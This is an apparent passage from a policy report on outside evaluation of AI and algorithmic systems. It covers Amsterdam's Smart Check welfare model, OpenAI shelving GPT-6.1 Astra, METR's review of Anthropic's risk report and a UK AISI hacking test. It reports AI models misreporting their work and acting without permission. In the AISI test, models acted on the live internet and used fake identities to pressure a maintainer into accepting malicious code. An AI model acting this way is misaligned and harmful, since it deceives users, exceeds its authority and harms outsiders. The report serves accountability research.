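|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model questions and read its answers | The evaluator learns of dangerous abilities or ways around safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind its words, or train it further on chosen data | Someone works out parts of the model's design |
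| White-box | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Someone reconstructs parts of the model itself |

Grey-box access saves time on tests with short answers because the evaluator can read the probability of an answer directly instead of asking the model the same question hundreds of times. Most outside evaluators have had only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had received full white-box access to a closed model, though they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

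Evaluators also need to know what the developer has already found. After one evaluation, OpenAI gave the research organisation METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. In the hacking example, an evaluator who measured 41 would learn from such a statement that the company had seen nothing to contradict that score, but would have to trust that the company had not overlooked its own score of 48.

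### Reasons for the limits

Charnock and colleagues discuss three main reasons for limiting evaluators' access: security, trade secrets and the staff time needed to supervise them. A long evaluation can also delay a release, and if the developer starts it earlier, the model may change so much that the results no longer apply. The researchers inferred these reasons mainly from published work, so they cannot show how much each one influences a company's decisions.

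Outside evaluation creates a real security risk, because an evaluator who finds a way around a model's safeguards has information that a criminal would want. The developer can limit this risk by keeping the model on its own servers, restricting what each evaluator sees and recording what they do. Banks and drug companies already let outsiders inspect sensitive material under similar controls. These controls do not reduce the pressure to release quickly. A developer racing its rivals saves three weeks by giving evaluators one week instead of four, whether or not it is also worried about theft.

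Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues also described a conflict between evaluation schedules and the pressure to release quickly. They said that developers gave access voluntarily and that people judged evaluators mostly by reputation. An evaluator known for harsh public criticism might therefore find it harder to get access to the next model. Outsiders cannot always question the evaluators, because some developers do not name them. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives Google DeepMind as an example.

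Outside evaluators' access may now be improving. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Until then, most outside evaluators had been unable to see developers' live internal systems, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes, and so could not easily judge whether internal safeguards worked. An embedded evaluator could check, for instance, whether staff actually review monitoring alerts.

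The arrangement has already led to disputes over what evaluators may publish, and their time and access to information remain limited. The hired auditors in the 2022 survey similarly needed the client's permission to publish. Confidentiality agreements protect the developer's secrets, but they can also stop evaluators from describing how the developer treated them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of audits under the EU's law on online platforms, could not verify what the auditors said they had done, and its researchers thought that confidentiality agreements might rule out interviews.

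## Cases in which an assessment did or did not change a decision

Confidentiality agreements keep many assessments from the public, so outsiders seldom learn whether a bad result stopped a project. Four recent cases have enough of a public record to show whether the assessment changed the decision. In one, a real city built a system similar to the benefits scorer.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen every new welfare application and flag those to investigate. Caseworkers had done this by hand. Investigators can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced, and payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures reported in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). The city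 wanted to investigate fewer people and catch more errors, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

The city's own analysts tested the model for bias. The city also carried out a data protection impact assessment and a human rights assessment, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. EU privacy law requires the data protection assessment when the risk to people is high, but the AI Act's duty to assess fundamental rights did not yet apply, and no law set a maximum level of bias. The pressure to correct bias came from the city itself, and staff knew it would cancel the project if they failed.

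The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, told the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped age and some other variables in response but continued the project.

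Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures of how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
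| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That share is the product of two other figures in the table:

share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

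For non-Dutch applicants, 0.530 × 0.333 is 0.177. If the model flags non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants, the two groups' products can be equal only if a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants is wrong. The city could therefore meet its own definition of fairness and fail another reasonable one.

The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. For applicants with a non-Western nationality, they gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation and more to cases that had not. They did the opposite for applicants with a Western nationality. Afterwards, the difference nearly disappeared. The analysts did not try to correct other gaps, and the gap between parents and people without children grew.

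In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model, and the bias changed direction.

| Group comparison | Before correction | After correction | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | About equal | Dutch more likely |
| Sex | Men 14% more likely | Men still more likely | Women 22% more likely |

The model also flagged more people for investigation, although it was meant to flag fewer. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

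The city's own account, on the research site openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable to the model. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so either comparison with the old method is uncertain.

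The two accounts may conflict less on bias than they seem to. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women would be 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a gap of that size could be chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 percentage point lower for women to about 5 points higher.

### Why the city stopped

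In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the Smart Check pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The pilot could continue only if he was certain that the model avoided unintended discrimination, and he could not be. Under this condition, an inconclusive result was enough to stop the pilot. If the rule had instead required proof of discrimination before the city had to act, the pilot could have continued.

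Groot Wassink also faced pressure beyond the test results. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, recommended ending the project that same month, and Groot Wassink later said that political parties would have rightly criticised him for presenting a biased algorithm. Stopping was also fairly cheap. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and the pilot had already cast doubt on the projected savings. Some staff, however, wanted another 12 months to improve the model.

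De Zwart thought no adjustment could make it legitimate to judge people by data on others' past behaviour. The opposing argument is that caseworkers were biased too. The city's tests had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the city's return to relying on caseworkers "a bit like no decision". He is right that removing the model did not make the process fair. But caseworkers' bias justifies using a model only if the model does better, and the pilot had not shown that it did.

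### A release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI had its own researchers test the model and measured it against its own standards. Developers of such models have legal duties to assess or disclose risks, but nobody outside OpenAI ordered the company to hold this model back.

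Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model performed worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release.

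On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest AI model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company said it would work on the safety of future models instead.

A company has little reason to invent a fault that stops it from launching a product, so the admission is fairly good evidence that the tests found something serious. But Jain described the faults without giving the scores or the pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI also had some commercial reason for the decision, because a business would not want a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a fault that customers never notice, such as an ability to help someone make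 a weapon.

OpenAI slowed the release of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety tests after finding that its hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It then released the model but limited the most powerful of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers. A developer can sometimes keep a dangerous ability from most users in this way, but a tendency to act without permission is harder to contain because it can appear in any task.

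OpenAI had also tightened its rules over the summer. It says it paused some training for two weeks and raised its safety thresholds after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) that can block a model even from internal use, though OpenAI wrote these rules itself and can relax them.

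### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the chance that the company's models will contribute to a catastrophe. One part covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its argument rests on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, unknown misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog.

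The research organisation METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Such reporting began voluntarily. Anthropic staff described the first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for duties the company might later face under its own safety policy. METR reviewed that report too.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Limited abilities will stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"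 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the report could not check those examples to see whether the reviewers were right.

METR could not use the review to make Anthropic withdraw a model, strengthen its monitoring or publish the examples. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say that after the company's comments they changed minor wording and improved some of their methods, but did not change their conclusions. The review covered the models as they stood in July, so it came too late to inform the decisions to start using them.

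METR had better terms for its next review, which covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic could still remove information that was not public, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding depended on the missing information. Without such disclosure, readers cannot tell whether anything was removed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

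In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The reviewers still criticised Anthropic in October, though nobody can know what a reviewer with weaker ties would have written. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could respond to a review it disliked by declining the next one.

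In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes a problem that even a reviewer with full legal powers would face. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement. Publishing more of the evidence would let other researchers dispute that judgement, but it would not settle what "low" means.

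### A test that reached real people

From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models with their developers' consent, measured the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models ran without the safeguards that normally limit such behaviour. The institute had also deliberately given them internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

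The AI Security Institute found 19 instances across 122 attempts in which the models went beyond the test and acted on the live internet, according to its technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that fake online identities were used to try to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused it, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

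The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August. It described what happened as "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action", according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. It is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and has searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

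These are the institute's own rules. Another tester could still run the same task with an open connection and nobody watching.

### Who is responsible for harm done by a test

If the malicious code had spread, the people harmed could have blamed several organisations. The institute has the weakest excuse, because it designed the test, left the connection open and could have watched the models as they worked. The developer may know more about how its model tends to behave, and would share the blame if it had failed to disclose a known danger, whereas the maintainer had not agreed to anything.

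Who is responsible for damage depends on the facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in tests that an outside partner had built. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In these cases, the company that set up the connection would be the first to answer for any damage, followed by anyone who should have checked the connection.

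The EU's AI Act holds a provider liable, under existing law, for damage caused by testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions before selling it. The Act has no equivalent rule for outsiders who test general-purpose models, and it would not bind a British institute in any case. In Britain, a victim would probably have to argue negligence and show that the tester could have foreseen the harm.

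Victims can't sue over an incident they don't know about. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed one of its four incidents. The company found it in August, seven months after it happened, while gathering records to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and notified everyone affected. A duty to monitor tests as they run and to tell outsiders promptly would have helped those people more than a right to sue.

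Strict liability would also have a drawback, because a tester afraid of lawsuits might cut every outside connection. The test would then be less likely to reveal how a model behaves when it can reach real people. The institute learned something important about these models by accident. It could try to learn the same thing with convincing copies of outside websites, but these take time to build, and the model may still recognise them as copies.

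### Independence without power

| Case | Duty or promise | Assessor | Who could stop the system | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Privacy law required an assessment; the city set the condition on discrimination | City staff, with outside advisers | The city | The city ended the project |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own standards | OpenAI staff | OpenAI | OpenAI shelved the release |
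| Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic's own policy | METR, under terms agreed with Anthropic | Anthropic | Later reviews had better terms; no known effect on a release |
| UK hacking test | Voluntary cooperation | A government institute | The institute could stop the test; developers controlled the models | The institute changed its testing |

No law forced the decision in any of these cases. The organisations that owned the two systems that were stopped had assessed them, while the most independent critics, the Participation Council and METR, could only advise. Smart Check ended about 20 months after the Participation Council asked for it to be stopped.

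These cases don't show that self-assessment works better than outside review. An owner can act on its own findings immediately, while an outsider has to persuade the owner first, so product cancellations will often follow bad internal results. The useful comparison would be between outsiders who can stop a system and outsiders who can't, but none of the outsiders in these cases had that power.

Amsterdam had decided before its pilot that discrimination would end the project, and an elected official had to defend the result to a council. This suggests that a company or agency could easily improve its assessments by publishing a similar commitment before testing begins, so that others would notice if it later changed the limit.

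### Why these cases became public

Organisations control much of what outsiders see. When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for its documents in 2023, the city handed them over immediately. It was confident at the time that it had built a fair system, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. In other investigations, the same reporters fought for more than a year to get such material. Rotterdam told them it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, so neither body had results from such checks to publish.

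The other cases passed through similar filters. OpenAI could have dropped its model without explaining why, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review.

Selective publication could make assessments seem to change decisions more often than they do. Suppose 100 assessments find a serious fault, and the organisation stops the system in 20 cases and goes ahead in 80. If 10 of the 20 become public but only 4 of the 80, the system was stopped in 71 per cent of the public cases, compared with 20 per cent of all cases. Journalists could skew the sample the other way, because scandals attract more coverage than cautious decisions. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so four cases cannot show how often assessments change decisions.

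These cases can still disprove general claims. GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the claim that a company will never hold back a product because of its own tests. Smart Check passed the city's main bias test, which used past applications, and then failed with live applicants, so passing such a test does not guarantee that a model is safe to use.

It is much harder to find out what happened to the applicants afterwards. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, which would help show whether people were better off without the model, but by June 2025 the city had postponed it several times.
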